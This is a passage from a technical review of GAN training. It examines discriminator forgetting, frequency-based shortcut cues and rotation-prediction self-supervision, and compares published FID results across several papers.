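Mangalam and Garg measured the discriminator's features in a small GAN, a DCGAN trained on Stacked MNIST. Each image in this dataset combines three digits in its colour channels, which gives 1,000 possible combinations. As training went on, they fitted a simple classifier to the discriminator's second-to-last layer to identify the combination in real images. The classifier's accuracy fell close to the level for a discriminator with random weights, and then the generator collapsed completely. This order fits the idea that forgetting causes collapse. But the generator was already covering fewer and fewer combinations before the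 final collapse, so the causation could also run the other way.

### Protecting important weights

If overwriting is the problem, methods that prevent it should improve GANs. In *Generative Adversarial Network Training is a Continual Learning Problem*, Liang, Li and colleagues (2018) first tested for overwriting without changing any labels. They trained a DCGAN on MNIST and saved 70,000 generated images at regular intervals. They then reset the discriminator and trained it to convergence on each saved set in turn. After training on each new set, the discriminator was much worse at recognising images from the previous set as generated. This is a cleaner demonstration than the classifier experiment, although Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a GAN's discriminator does not normally converge before the generator changes.

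To reduce the forgetting, they used elastic weight consolidation (EWC), a method from continual learning that adds the penalty

$$\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i F_i\,(\theta_i-\theta_i^*)^2$$

to the discriminator's loss. Here $\theta_i$ is a weight, $\theta_i^*$ is its value at the end of an earlier task, and $F_i$ is the squared gradient of the earlier loss with respect to that weight. A weight that strongly affected the earlier loss becomes expensive to change, while the others remain free. Synaptic intelligence uses the same penalty but measures a weight's importance by how much its changes reduced the loss over the whole of the earlier task. GAN training has no clear boundaries between tasks, so Liang and colleagues declared a new one every fixed number of iterations and let the influence of old tasks fade. In the saved-set experiment, EWC made the forgetting less severe but did not stop it.

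Another experiment used complete GANs trained on the ring of eight Gaussians, with ten runs for each method. Real data would get an Inception Score of about 7.87. The divergence in the table measures the mismatch between the real and generated distributions, so lower is better.

| Change to the discriminator | Inception Score | Divergence |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.84 ± 2.33 | 19.55 |
| Pull all weights towards zero | 5.97 ± 1.67 | 15.19 |
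| Spectral normalisation | 6.76 ± 2.02 | 13.37 |
| Pull all weights towards their past average | 7.31 ± 0.16 | 13.32 |
| Synaptic intelligence | 7.58 ± 0.24 | 11.88 |
| EWC | 7.67 ± 0.11 | 11.90 |

EWC and synaptic intelligence did best, but pulling every weight towards its past average gave about 92% of EWC's gain in Inception Score without identifying which weights mattered. Much of the benefit may therefore come from making the discriminator change more slowly. Liang and colleagues note that EWC can be seen as doing this weight by weight.

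On images the gains were smaller. EWC reduced DCGAN's FID from 12.52 to 10.92 on CelebA and from 41.44 to 34.84 on CIFAR-10. It reduced the CIFAR-10 FID less for GANs that already had a gradient penalty (30.23 to 29.67) or spectral normalisation (27.21 to 25.51), as expected if those methods already prevent some forgetting. These are each model's best scores, reported without the spread between runs, so the 0.56 improvement with the gradient penalty might be noise.

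### Replaying old images

A simpler approach is to keep old generated images and go on showing them to the discriminator. Shrivastava, Pfister and colleagues (2016) did this in *Learning from Simulated and Unsupervised Images through Adversarial Training*, where they trained a network to make computer-rendered pictures of eyes look like photographs. Half of the altered images in each discriminator batch came from the current network and half from a buffer of its earlier outputs. They then used the altered images to train a second network to estimate gaze direction, and tested it on real photographs. The average error was 7.8 degrees with the buffer and 12.2 degrees without it. Training on the unaltered renderings gave 11.2 degrees, so adversarial training without the buffer gave a larger error than no adversarial training. The images made without the buffer had obvious artefacts around the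 corners of the eyes, and they suggest that such artefacts return once the discriminator has forgotten them.

Replay has not always worked so well. *Connecting Generative Adversarial Networks and Actor-Critic Methods* (2016) mentions an attempt with a buffer of old images that failed to produce correct samples in the long run, even for simple distributions. In *ColdGANs*, Scialom, Dray and colleagues (2020) replaced 1% of the discriminator's training examples with old samples in a GAN that writes text. Removing the replay barely changed the results: one score for generated questions fell from 20.55 to 20.52, and another for summaries from 16.86 to 16.72. They had added replay because a discriminator gave text from the current generator a 23% probability of being human, and text from one epoch earlier 31%. However, this discriminator seems to have trained only on the later text. If so, it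 had failed to generalise to the earlier text, not forgotten it. It also still rated the earlier text, on average, as more likely to be machine-written than human.

Storing past generators instead of their images lets the discriminator train on fresh samples from each stage of training. *Fictitious GAN* (2018) trains each network against a queue of past versions of the other.

### New discriminators against old generators

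In *Skill Rating for Generative Models*, Olsson, Bhupatiraju and colleagues (2018) ran tournaments between saved generators and discriminators to measure the generators' quality, but the matches also test forgetting. In one experiment, a GAN's generator had mastered a single Gaussian distribution by iteration 8,000, and from then on the discriminators no longer gave useful judgements of any generator, old or new. The formula for the optimal discriminator allows this when the generator is nearly perfect. Discriminators trained against ten past generators could still judge old samples.

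A more realistic experiment used 20 checkpoints from one DCGAN run on photographs of house numbers. The generator never became perfect, and it changed gradually, as in normal training. Olsson and colleagues matched every discriminator with every generator and calculated how often each generator fooled its opponents. Later generators did better, and the results agreed well with a standard measure of image quality. The researchers describe matches between early generators and later discriminators as among the most informative, which would be surprising if the later discriminators had broadly forgotten what early images looked like. Wholesale forgetting like that seen on the ring therefore does not seem inevitable in convolutional GANs, at least on a fairly simple dataset.

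Olsson and colleagues also damaged real photographs and had the discriminators judge them. The discriminators were extremely sensitive to added noise, even at low levels, but hardly reacted to blur. Generators often produce noisy images early in training, so Olsson and colleagues suspect that the discriminators learned to penalise noise then. If so, some discriminators may have kept penalising noise after the generator had stopped producing it. But the test pooled discriminators from every stage of training, so the early ones may account for much of the sensitivity to noise.

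## Frequency tests of which cues discriminators rely on

The discriminators that Olsson and colleagues tested reacted strongly to added noise but hardly at all to blur. Both changes mostly alter an image's fine detail, so fine detail is an obvious place to look for a shortcut. Several groups have changed the fine detail while leaving the coarse structure alone. Some find that discriminators rely on fine detail too much, while others find that they miss it.

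### Splitting an image by frequency

The spatial frequency of a pattern is how often its brightness rises and falls across the image. A sky that darkens gradually consists of low frequencies, while hair, sharp edges and pixel-level noise need high ones. The discrete Fourier transform describes an $N\times N$ image $I$ as a sum of striped waves:

$$I(x,y)=\frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{u,v}c_{u,v}\,e^{2\pi i(ux+vy)/N}$$

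The size of each coefficient $c_{u,v}$ gives the strength of one wave, and its phase gives the position of the wave's stripes. If the zero-frequency coefficient is at the centre of the grid, a coefficient's distance from the centre is its frequency. To split an image at radius $R$, one zeroes the coefficients outside $R$ in one copy of the grid and those inside $R$ in another, then transforms both copies back into images. The low-frequency image looks like a blurred original, and the high-frequency image looks like faint outlines on grey. Their sum is exactly the original. One can also combine the low frequencies of one image with the high frequencies of another.

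For a 32-by-32 CIFAR-10 image, the corners of the frequency grid are about 22.6 from the centre. A split at radius $R=16$ puts just over a fifth of the 1,024 coefficients in the high-frequency part, a split at $R=18$ puts about a tenth there, and a split at $R=20$ puts only about 25 coefficients there.

### Swapping high frequencies

Li, Xia and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring The Effect of High-frequency Components in GANs Training*, tested the discriminator of SNGAN, a GAN with spectral normalisation, on CIFAR-10. They replaced the high frequencies of each real image with those of either another real image or a generated one. Neither replacement matches the rest of the image, so the mismatch alone cannot explain a difference in score. At every cutoff radius, the real images got a lower average score with generated high frequencies than with real ones. Generated images also scored higher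 with high frequencies from real images than with those from other generated images. The discriminator had therefore learned some difference between real and generated high frequencies.

Li and colleagues also show a few images, split at $R=10$, whose high frequencies alone get the same score as the whole image. The low-frequency copies look much more like the originals but get different scores. Li and colleagues conclude that the discriminator uses high frequencies as a shortcut. However, a strong response to high frequencies does not show that the discriminator neglects low ones. Testing that would require combining real and generated low frequencies with the same kind of high-frequency detail and comparing the scores. Li and colleagues made the necessary images but do not discuss this comparison.

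Their results for images with no high frequencies are harder to explain. Real images without their high frequencies scored higher than real images with high frequencies from another real image, and generated images also scored higher without their high frequencies. Perhaps the discriminator penalises faulty detail but not missing detail, which would fit its insensitivity to blur in the earlier tests. But the discriminator never trained on such smooth images, so its scores for them may mean little. The problem is worse for images that contain only high frequencies, which look nothing like the training data.

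### Training without the high frequencies

Li and colleagues propose two remedies. Filtering removes all coefficients beyond $R$ from both real and generated images before they reach the discriminator. Swapping leaves real images alone and gives each generated image the high frequencies of a real one. With either remedy, the discriminator cannot use high frequencies to separate the two groups, and the generator gets no gradient for its own high frequencies. They tried both remedies on SNGAN, on SS-GAN and on InfoMax-GAN, which adds a different self-supervised task. These are the FID scores on CelebA:

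| GAN | Unchanged | Filtering | Swapping |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNGAN | 12.46 | 7.17 | 10.43 |
| SS-GAN | 8.90 | 6.21 | 7.44 |
| InfoMax-GAN | 21.52 | 6.59 | 6.25 |

Filtering improved the score by 42.5% for SNGAN, 30.2% for SS-GAN and about 69% for InfoMax-GAN. On the four other datasets, the gains were between 2% and 12%. The InfoMax-GAN gain is large in large part because the unchanged model did much worse than plain SNGAN. The scores use the best radius for each dataset and do not include the variation between runs.

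The SS-GAN result suggests that rotation prediction did not remove the problem. If rotation prediction and filtering fixed the same problem, filtering should help much less in a GAN that already uses rotation prediction. Filtering improved SS-GAN less than SNGAN on CelebA, but it improved SS-GAN more on the other four datasets, though sometimes only slightly. This is an inference, because Li and colleagues did not run the swapping test on SS-GAN's discriminator, and filtering may help for reasons unrelated to shortcuts.

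Another of their experiments, on CIFAR-10, in effect planted a shortcut. They filtered only the generated images, and only when updating the discriminator, so missing detail always marked an image as generated, whatever the generator did. With $R=20$, which removed only the corners of the frequency grid, the FID was 20.07, against 20.05 for the unchanged SNGAN. With $R=18$ it was 68, and with $R=14$ it was 350. Presumably the discriminator learned to treat detail as a sign of a real image, so the generator could raise its score by adding detail of any kind. A permanent shortcut can therefore ruin training, although the one at $R=20$ did no measurable harm.

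They also filtered both real and generated images when updating the discriminator but not when updating the generator. At $R=12$ the FID was again 350, compared with 21.29 when they filtered everywhere. A discriminator trained only on filtered images gave the generator useless guidance on unfiltered ones, which is a good reason to distrust the scores that ordinary discriminators give to filtered images.

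### Discriminators that miss high frequencies

Chen, Li and colleagues (2020), a different group from the one behind SS-GAN, reach the opposite conclusion in *SSD-GAN*. A discriminator shrinks its internal image several times, for example by averaging each 2-by-2 block. Blurring before shrinking removes high frequencies, while shrinking without blurring turns them into false low-frequency patterns, an effect called aliasing. The group argues that in both cases the discriminator cannot judge fine detail, so training does not push the generator to get it right.

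To test whether a discriminator responds to high frequencies, researchers changed their strength in different bands of 1,000 real photographs and gave the results to the discriminator of StyleGAN, a GAN known for realistic faces. Its average output stayed roughly the same unless they altered a wide band. In a small example where the only real image was a 16-by-16 checkerboard, a standard GAN failed to reproduce the pattern.

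Their remedy is a small classifier $C$ that receives only the image's spectrum, averaged over all directions to give one number per frequency. They write this summary as $\phi(x)$ and combine the two verdicts:

$$D^{ss}(x)=\lambda D(x)+(1-\lambda)\,C(\phi(x))$$

with $\lambda=0.5$. No gradient passes through $C$ to the generator, so $C$ does not indicate how to correct the spectrum. It only gives more weight to generated images whose spectrum looks wrong. FID fell from 4.40 to 4.06 for StyleGAN on faces, and from 25.87 to 15.17 for SNGAN on bedrooms.

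The explanation has two weak points. First, Chen, Li and colleagues demonstrate the loss of detail by shrinking raw photographs, but a discriminator applies convolutions first. A filter that responds to a checkerboard can turn it into a uniformly strong signal, which survives both blurring and averaging. Second, they tried a discriminator that shrinks images with a wavelet transform, which keeps all the high frequencies, and its FID on bedrooms was 148.05, far worse than the ordinary SNGAN's. They suggest that the extra detail made it hard to learn meaningful features, which is close to the argument for filtering.

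When Li and colleagues added SSD-GAN's classifier to SNGAN on CIFAR-10, FID fell from 20.05 to 16.73. Filtering high frequencies out of the discriminator's images instead gave 18.54. Combining the two, with the classifier receiving the full spectrum and the main discriminator receiving filtered images, gave 15.40. Both methods lowered FID, although one supplies more information about high frequencies and the other removes it, so a better FID is weak evidence for the diagnosis that motivated a method.

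### Oversensitivity to high frequencies

In *F-Drop&Match*, Yamaguchi and Kanai (2021) added faint stripes to images, one frequency at a time and always at the same strength, and measured how much the discriminator's output changed. Discriminators from SNGAN and StyleGAN2-ADA reacted most to high frequencies. They argue that such a discriminator is easy to fool with small changes in detail, so the generator learns to make those instead of realistic images.

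F-Drop is a filter much like the one above, but it uses the discrete cosine transform, which avoids the false high frequencies that the Fourier transform creates at an image's borders. At their usual setting it removes about 9% of the coefficients. F-Match adds a term to the generator's loss that penalises differences between the average frequency coefficients of a real and a generated batch, so the generator still has a target for the detail that F-Drop hides. They trained each SNGAN three times:

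| FID | CIFAR-10 | CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| SNGAN | 14.3 ± 0.73 | 7.98 ± 0.13 |
| With F-Drop | 14.1 ± 0.81 | 6.86 ± 0.47 |
| With F-Match | 12.8 ± 0.53 | 6.78 ± 0.16 |
| With both | 10.7 ± 0.92 | 6.78 ± 0.11 |

Filtering alone barely changed FID on CIFAR-10 and improved it by 14% on CelebA, compared with 42.5% in the other study. Both groups' filtered models reached an FID of about 7 on CelebA, so the results differ mostly because the unfiltered SNGAN baselines did. Yamaguchi and Kanai kept the best checkpoint from each run, which may have improved their baseline. For StyleGAN2-ADA, F-Drop and F-Match together reduced FID from 4.30 to 4.05 on human faces and from 3.05 to 2.62 on wild animals.

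They also tried SSD-GAN's method, with mixed results. It lowered SNGAN's FID slightly on CIFAR-10, to 13.4, but raised it from 34.7 to 35.6 on STL-10, another set of small photographs. With the WGAN-GP model on CIFAR-100, the method raised FID from 25.2 to 45.0.

### Frequency or magnitude

Faults in the fine detail of generated images could come from the generator or the discriminator, so Schwarz, Liao and Geiger (2021) tested each separately in *On the Frequency Bias of Generative Models*. They first trained generators without a discriminator, using a pixel-by-pixel loss to reproduce ten images. Generators that enlarge their internal image by interpolating between neighbouring pixels produced too little high-frequency content, while those that insert zeros between pixels tended to leave checkerboard patterns. Adding a loss on the spectrum removed the checkerboards, so these generators could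 avoid such patterns when the training signal penalised them.

Schwarz and colleagues tested the discriminator by replacing the generator with ten adjustable images, each paired with one target image that served as real data. The discriminator's gradient changed the adjustable images' pixels directly. Some targets were artificial, with equally strong peaks at a low and a high frequency. The adjustable images acquired both peaks at about the same speed, whichever downsampling method the discriminator used. They matched the targets badly at frequencies with little power, including those between the two peaks. Schwarz and colleagues conclude that discriminators have difficulty with weak frequencies, not high ones. The two are easy to confuse because the high frequencies in photographs are the weak ones.

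Discriminators that shrink the image still led to somewhat worse reconstructions. On CelebA, the reconstructions had a signal-to-noise ratio of 24.2 to 25.5 decibels, compared with 28.1 for a discriminator that does not shrink the image. The test used ten images, which is very different from normal GAN training, but the pattern held with other numbers of images.

Magnitude helps to explain the conflict between the other tests, which differ in almost every respect:

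| Test | Discriminator | Change to the image | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | SNGAN | Swap in real or generated detail | Average score |
| Chen, Li and colleagues | StyleGAN | Strengthen or weaken existing detail | Average score |
| Yamaguchi and Kanai | SNGAN, StyleGAN2-ADA | Add stripes of fixed strength | Average size of the change in score |

In natural images, power is roughly inversely proportional to the square of frequency, according to Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) in *Adversarial Training for Pixel Diffusion*. A wave with ten times the frequency of another therefore has about a tenth of the amplitude, and strengthening it by half changes the pixels only a tenth as much as strengthening the other by half. Adding stripes of fixed strength changes the pixels by the same amount at every frequency. A discriminator could easily ignore a small pixel change and react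 to a large one.

The measures also differ. If altering detail raises the scores of some photographs and lowers others, the average score may not change, but the average size of the change will be large. StyleGAN may also be less sensitive than SNGAN because it blurs before each shrinking step, while SNGAN averages without blurring. The blurring cannot be the whole explanation, because StyleGAN2-ADA also reacted to high-frequency stripes. The swapping test is the most relevant to shortcuts because only it uses the detail that distinguishes generated images from real ones.

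Schwarz and colleagues also raise doubts about how much a high-frequency cue matters for image quality. A simple classifier trained only on the shape of the high-frequency end of the spectrum separated StyleGAN2's faces from real ones with 99% accuracy. The same generator had an FID of 2.8, so a generator can leave an easy cue and still produce very good images. Adding a second discriminator for the spectrum helped StyleGAN2 match the spectrum of dog photographs (the classifier's accuracy fell from 92% to 66%), but FID worsened from 7.4 to 12.1. In their small GANs, SSD-GAN's method also worsened FID, from 31.0 to 33.7 on faces and from 106.1 to 119.3 on cats.

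### Blurring what the discriminator receives

Arandjelović and Zisserman (2019), in *Object Discovery with a Copy-Pasting GAN*, studied a task whose shortcut is known in advance. Their generator marks a region of one image and pastes it into another, and the discriminator judges whether the result is real. The generator is meant to learn to outline whole objects, because a pasted half-object looks wrong. But the discriminator can instead detect the edges of the pasted region, so Arandjelović and Zisserman blurred every image it received.

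They ran each version ten times on computer-rendered scenes of simple objects. In three pairs of otherwise identical versions, blurring raised the share of runs that did not collapse by 30 percentage points, from 30% to 60%, from 50% to 80% and from 40% to 70%. Each difference is only three runs in ten, but it was consistent across the pairs. On an easier dataset, every run was already stable, and blurring slightly reduced the share of images in which the generator found an object, for example from 95.6% to 92.7%. They attribute this kind of drop to the generator no longer being penalized for sloppy outlines. F-Match addresses the same drawback of hiding detail by giving the generator another source of feedback.

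### Cues in more recent discriminators

Recent work on diffusion models, which generate an image by removing noise in steps, often adds a discriminator to make them faster or sharper. Liu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *High-Fidelity Two-Step Image Generation via Teacher-Aligned End-to-End Distillation*, trained a two-step model to imitate an eight-step one. When the discriminator's "real" images were photographs, the two-step model produced pronounced artefacts and its adversarial loss kept rising. When they were images from the eight-step model, the artefacts disappeared and the loss levelled off. They argue that diffusion images differ from photographs in texture and frequency statistics, that the two-step model cannot easily correct these differences, and that a discriminator with such a reliable cue is less likely to learn to detect more useful faults. A shortcut of this kind should do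 lasting damage. But they did not measure which cues the discriminator used, and the eight-step model's images may be easier to imitate in every respect.

*Efficient Hybrid Distillation* (2026) similarly argues that a discriminator can overfit to trivial artefacts where real and generated images do not overlap, and that this leads to mode collapse. Adding moderate noise to both kinds of image gave an FID of 2.31. Restricting training to heavier noise gave 9.98, because heavier noise hides the images' structure as well as the artefacts.

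Attention to high frequencies can also be useful. Lin and colleagues took a finished diffusion model whose images had too little fine detail and continued training it with an added discriminator. The high frequencies in its images moved close to those of real photographs, and FID fell from 33.27 to 28.59. Sharpening the original model's images until their spectrum matched lowered FID only to 32.3, so the model had learned more from the discriminator than how much detail to add. The improvement came with discriminators built on frozen, pretrained image networks, while those trained from scratch left FID between 32.5 and 33.5.

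Fake-image detectors classify images as real or fake, as a discriminator does, but they train on a fixed dataset. *Frequency Bias Matters* (2025) finds that they rely on high-frequency patterns that are easy to learn but unstable, and therefore fail on images from GANs not represented in their training data.

Discriminators also respond to coarse cues such as brightness and colour. *Examining Pathological Bias in a Generative Adversarial Network Discriminator* (Grissom, Lei and colleagues, 2024) reports the scores that StyleGAN3's discriminator gave to the real face photographs it was trained on. Brighter and redder images got higher scores, and darker images, including many of people with darker skin, got lower ones. Pink hair was common among the 100 highest-scoring photographs, although it is rare in the dataset. Grissom and colleagues call this pathological because the frequency of such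 colours in the training data cannot explain it. However, the optimal score also depends on the generated images, so a high score for pink hair is correct if StyleGAN3 generates it even more rarely than it appears in the photographs.

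## Training comparisons with and without rotation prediction

To test whether rotation prediction improves a GAN's images, researchers train the same GAN with and without it and compare FID. Chen and colleagues first did this for SS-GAN in 2018, and several groups have since repeated the comparison. Rotation prediction usually lowered FID. The improvement was very large where the GAN failed to train without rotation prediction, and mostly modest where it already trained well.

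### How SS-GAN works

SS-GAN's discriminator is one network with two output layers, or heads. The first gives the usual real-or-generated score. The second gives four probabilities, one for each rotation. Both heads use the same internal features, so training the rotation head also changes the features available to the other one. With batches of 64 images, a round of training goes like this:

1. The first head scores upright real and generated images, as in an ordinary GAN.
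2. The program takes 16 of the real images and turns each by 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees, which gives 64 pictures. The second head predicts the angle of each.
3. The discriminator's weights take a step that reduces the errors of both heads.
4. The generator makes new images. The first head scores them upright, and the second predicts the angles of 16 of them turned four ways.
5. The generator's weights take a step towards images that the first head scores as real and whose angles the second head predicts correctly. The discriminator's weights stay fixed.

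The discriminator learns to predict rotation angles only from real images. If it also learned from generated images, the generator could make the angle easy to detect, for example by putting a bright mark in the top left corner of every picture before rotation. Rotating only a quarter of the batch keeps the extra computation small.

Let $x^r$ be the image $x$ turned by the angle $r$, and $Q(r\mid x^r)$ the probability that the second head gives to the correct angle. With $V$ as defined earlier, the discriminator minimises

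$$L_D=-V(D,G)-\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_{\text{data}}}\,\mathbb{E}_{r}\big[\log Q(r\mid x^r)\big]$$

and the generator minimises

$$L_G=V(D,G)-\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_g}\,\mathbb{E}_{r}\big[\log Q(r\mid x^r)\big]$$

with $\beta=1$ and $\alpha=0.2$. The two networks compete over $V$ but cooperate on rotation, since both losses fall when $Q$ rises.

The sign error in Chen and colleagues' value function carries over to their printed losses, but their rotation terms have the signs above. Taken literally, their formulas would train the discriminator to predict angles correctly but to confuse real images with generated ones. Hou, Shen and colleagues (2021) write the same method with consistent signs in *Self-Supervised GANs with Label Augmentation*. In the shorter version of the original work, Chen and colleagues also sum the rotation loss over the four angles instead of averaging it, so the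 same $\alpha$ and $\beta$ would weight it four times as heavily.

The experiments use the hinge loss instead of $V$. The generator minimises $-D$ on its own images, where $D$ now stands for the first head's unbounded output. The generator's rotation term is fairly small by comparison. If an image gives no clue to its angle, the rotation head can do no better than assign each angle a probability of 0.25, for a loss of $-\log 0.25\approx1.39$, or 0.28 after multiplying by $\alpha$. Replacing that image with one whose correct angle gets a probability of 1 therefore lowers the generator's loss by 0.28, as much as raising $D$ by 0.28 would.

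### The first results

Chen and colleagues used SNGAN as the baseline and kept its architecture and other settings when they added rotation prediction. They trained for 100,000 steps on CIFAR-10, LSUN bedroom photographs and CelebA-HQ celebrity faces, and for a million steps on ImageNet. All images except CIFAR-10's were 128 pixels wide. On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, which have class labels, they also trained a label-conditioned GAN, which receives the class of each image. Its results show how much human annotation would help.

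A variant of SS-GAN uses self-modulated batch normalisation in the generator. Batch normalisation brings a layer's activations to a standard mean and spread, then scales and shifts them by learned amounts. These amounts depend on the class in a label-conditioned generator, but on the noise vector $z$ in the self-modulated version, which therefore needs no labels. The table gives the best FID from three runs of each model.

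| Dataset | SNGAN | SS-GAN | SS-GAN, self-modulated | Label-conditioned GAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 19.73 | 17.11 | 15.65 | 15.60 |
| ImageNet | 56.67 | 47.56 | 43.87 | 42.07 |
| LSUN-Bedroom | 16.02 | 13.66 | 13.30 | – |
| CelebA-HQ | 23.77 | 26.11 | 24.36 | – |

Rotation prediction alone lowered FID by 13% to 16% on the first three datasets and raised it by 10% on faces. It closed a little over 60% of the gap to the label-conditioned GAN on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

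With self-modulated normalisation, SS-GAN came within 5% of the label-conditioned GAN. Chen and colleagues present this as recovering the benefits of labels without using any. But their comparison doesn't include a GAN with that normalisation and without rotation prediction. Adding the normalisation to SS-GAN lowered its ImageNet score by another 3.69 points, and it might have lowered the baseline's score by as much. Only the SS-GAN column shows the effect of rotation prediction separately, because that version doesn't use the normalisation.

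Picking the best of three runs hides failures, so these figures mostly show how each model performs when training goes well. Instability may still have affected the ImageNet scores, because baseline runs often diverged after 500,000 steps, while SS-GAN had the full million steps to improve.

### Mostly a gain in stability

Chen and colleagues also trained both models under nine settings, three times each. They varied the regularisation, the number of discriminator steps for each generator step, and the two Adam parameters that control how quickly the optimiser discounts past gradients. These are the mean FIDs:

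| Regularisation | Adam | Discriminator steps | CIFAR-10: SNGAN-type baseline | CIFAR-10: with rotation | ImageNet: baseline | ImageNet: with rotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient penalty, λ = 1 | 0, 0.9 | 1 | 121.05 | 25.80 | 183.36 | 80.67 |
| Gradient penalty, λ = 1 | 0, 0.9 | 2 | 28.11 | 26.98 | 85.13 | 83.08 |
| Gradient penalty, λ = 1 | 0.5, 0.999 | 1 | 78.54 | 25.89 | 104.73 | 91.63 |
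| Gradient penalty, λ = 10 | 0, 0.9 | 1 | 188.52 | 28.48 | 227.04 | 85.38 |
| Gradient penalty, λ = 10 | 0, 0.9 | 2 | 29.11 | 27.74 | 227.74 | 80.82 |
| Gradient penalty, λ = 10 | 0.5, 0.999 | 1 | 117.67 | 25.22 | 242.71 | 144.35 |
| Spectral normalisation | 0, 0.9 | 1 | 87.86 | 19.65 | 129.96 | 86.09 |
| Spectral normalisation | 0, 0.9 | 2 | 20.24 | 17.88 | 80.05 | 70.64 |
| Spectral normalisation | 0.5, 0.999 | 1 | 86.87 | 18.23 | 201.94 | 99.97 |

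(The ImageNet scores are higher than in the first table, presumably because these runs were shorter.)

Rotation prediction improved the mean in every row. On CIFAR-10, the baseline trained properly only in the three settings with two discriminator steps, where the gains were 1.1, 1.4 and 2.4 points. In the other six settings, the baseline failed or nearly failed, and the gains were between 53 and 160 points. SS-GAN's scores hardly depended on the number of discriminator steps.

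On CIFAR-10, a second discriminator step prevented the same failures as rotation prediction did. A simpler explanation than forgetting may be that, with one step per round, the discriminator learns too slowly to keep up with the generator, and the rotation loss speeds up its learning of useful features. The ImageNet results are harder to explain this way. With a gradient penalty of strength 10, a second step left the baseline at about 227, while rotation prediction brought it down to about 81.

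"Self-Supervised GANs via Auxiliary Rotation Loss" reports that SS-GAN did not collapse in the settings where the baseline did, counting an FID above 100 as collapse. The one exception in its table is ImageNet with the stronger gradient penalty and the slower Adam setting, where SS-GAN's mean FID was 144.35 with a standard deviation of 91.4, so at least one of its three runs collapsed too.

### A larger model, and GANs with some labels

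Chen and colleagues then trained a much larger network on ImageNet, using batches of 2,048 images and computing FID on 50,000 images. Over three runs, SS-GAN had a mean FID of 23.6 ± 0.1, and the same model without rotation prediction had 71.6 ± 66.3. The second model's standard deviation is nearly as large as its mean, so the size of the apparent threefold improvement is uncertain.

*High-Fidelity Image Generation With Fewer Labels* (Lucic, Tschannen and colleagues, 2019) reports almost the same figures, 23.6 ± 0.14 with rotation prediction and 71.7 ± 66.32 without. The two papers share several authors, and the figures probably come from the same runs. The 2019 paper also reports that one of the three baseline runs collapsed, and that the medians were 23.7 with rotation prediction and 25.3 without. Given the mean, median and standard deviation, the baseline runs must have scored about 24,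 25 and 165. So when the large model trained successfully, rotation prediction improved its FID by only one or two points. The difference in collapses is weak evidence by itself, because if both models collapsed in a third of runs, SS-GAN would still complete three runs without a collapse about 30% of the time.

Lucic and colleagues also added the rotation loss to GANs that use some labels. They trained a separate classifier on ImageNet with class labels for 5%, 10% or 20% of the images, used it to label the rest, and trained BigGAN, a large label-conditioned GAN, on the result. With all the true labels, BigGAN had an FID of 8.4. With the inferred labels, its mean FID was 11.0, 9.0 and 8.4 respectively. Adding the rotation loss, with $\alpha=0.2$ and $\beta=0.5$, lowered these scores by around 10% in most cases. BigGAN then matched its fully labelled score using 10% of the labels instead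 of 20%. In a simpler version, where the discriminator learns to classify the labelled images during GAN training, the rotation loss reduced FID by 5 to 10%.

These results are among the most informative because all of the partly labelled GANs trained stably, so a gain of 5 to 10% reflects better image quality or variety rather than fewer failed runs. The gain may be a low estimate for GANs without labels, because the separate classifier had already trained on rotation prediction alongside its labels. The GANs that used the classifier's labels therefore had some benefit from the task before it was added to the discriminator.

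A GAN can also benefit from rotation features that its discriminator never learned. Lucic and colleagues trained a separate network on rotation prediction alone, used its features to sort ImageNet into 50 clusters, and gave BigGAN the cluster numbers in place of class labels. The mean FID was 22.7, slightly better than the 23.6 from training the discriminator to predict rotations. Combining the two methods gave 21.9. Clusters help the GAN by splitting a hard dataset into easier parts, which has no obvious connection with forgetting.

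### One failed reproduction and one successful one

Tran, Tran and colleagues (2019), in *Self-supervised GAN*, tried to reproduce the CIFAR-10 result with Chen and colleagues' published code. They followed the recommended settings, wrote to Chen's group about the problem and searched widely for better settings. Their best FID was 20.47, compared with the published 15.65, and they got it with an unusual configuration of ten discriminator steps for each generator step.

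The published score of 15.65 is for the self-modulated variant of SS-GAN. If Tran and colleagues ran plain SS-GAN, their 20.47 should be compared with 17.11, which reduces the gap from 4.8 points to 3.4. Their result is still a clear failure, because it is worse than the published 19.73 for the baseline without rotation prediction.

Lee and Town (2020) had more success with *Mimicry*, a library in which they reimplemented six GANs. They checked each against its published score, using the original architecture, training conditions and number of images. Their SS-GAN got 17.61 ± 0.14 on CIFAR-10 over three runs, compared with 17.88 ± 0.64 in the original hyperparameter table. The plain SS-GAN result is therefore reproducible, and Tran and colleagues' trouble probably came from the published code or how they ran it. Lee and Town did not test the self-modulated variant, so their work does not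 confirm the 15.65.

Tran and colleagues did find gains when they added rotation prediction to their own GAN, Dist-GAN, which converges reliably. It trains an autoencoder, a network that compresses images and restores them, alongside the generator and discriminator. With rotation prediction, its FID fell from 17.61 ± 0.30 to 14.97 ± 0.29 on CIFAR-10 but only from 28.50 ± 0.49 to 27.98 ± 0.38 on STL-10. They got these scores after tuning the weights of both rotation terms, and the best weight for the generator's term was zero. On Stacked MNIST, their smaller network covered 907 of the 1,000 digit combinations with rotation prediction and 860 without. This difference is not very convincing because the baseline varied by 69 from run to run.

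In the same experiments, rotation prediction did not always keep training stable. On ImageNet images shrunk to 32 pixels, Dist-GAN with rotation prediction suffered serious mode collapse towards the end of training, so Tran and colleagues reported its best score from earlier in the run, 17.1.

### Seven datasets under the same conditions

After reproducing the published scores, Lee and Town trained SNGAN and SS-GAN on seven datasets, using the same settings for both and computing each FID from 50,000 images.

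| Dataset | Width in pixels | SNGAN | SS-GAN | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSUN-Bedroom | 128 | 25.87 | 12.02 | −54% |
| CIFAR-10 | 32 | 16.77 | 14.65 | −13% |
| STL-10 | 48 | 39.56 | 37.06 | −6% |
| ImageNet | 32 | 23.04 | 21.79 | −5% |
| CIFAR-100 | 32 | 22.61 | 22.18 | −2% |
| CelebA | 64 | 5.71 | 6.03 | +6% |
| CelebA | 128 | 12.93 | 15.18 | +17% |

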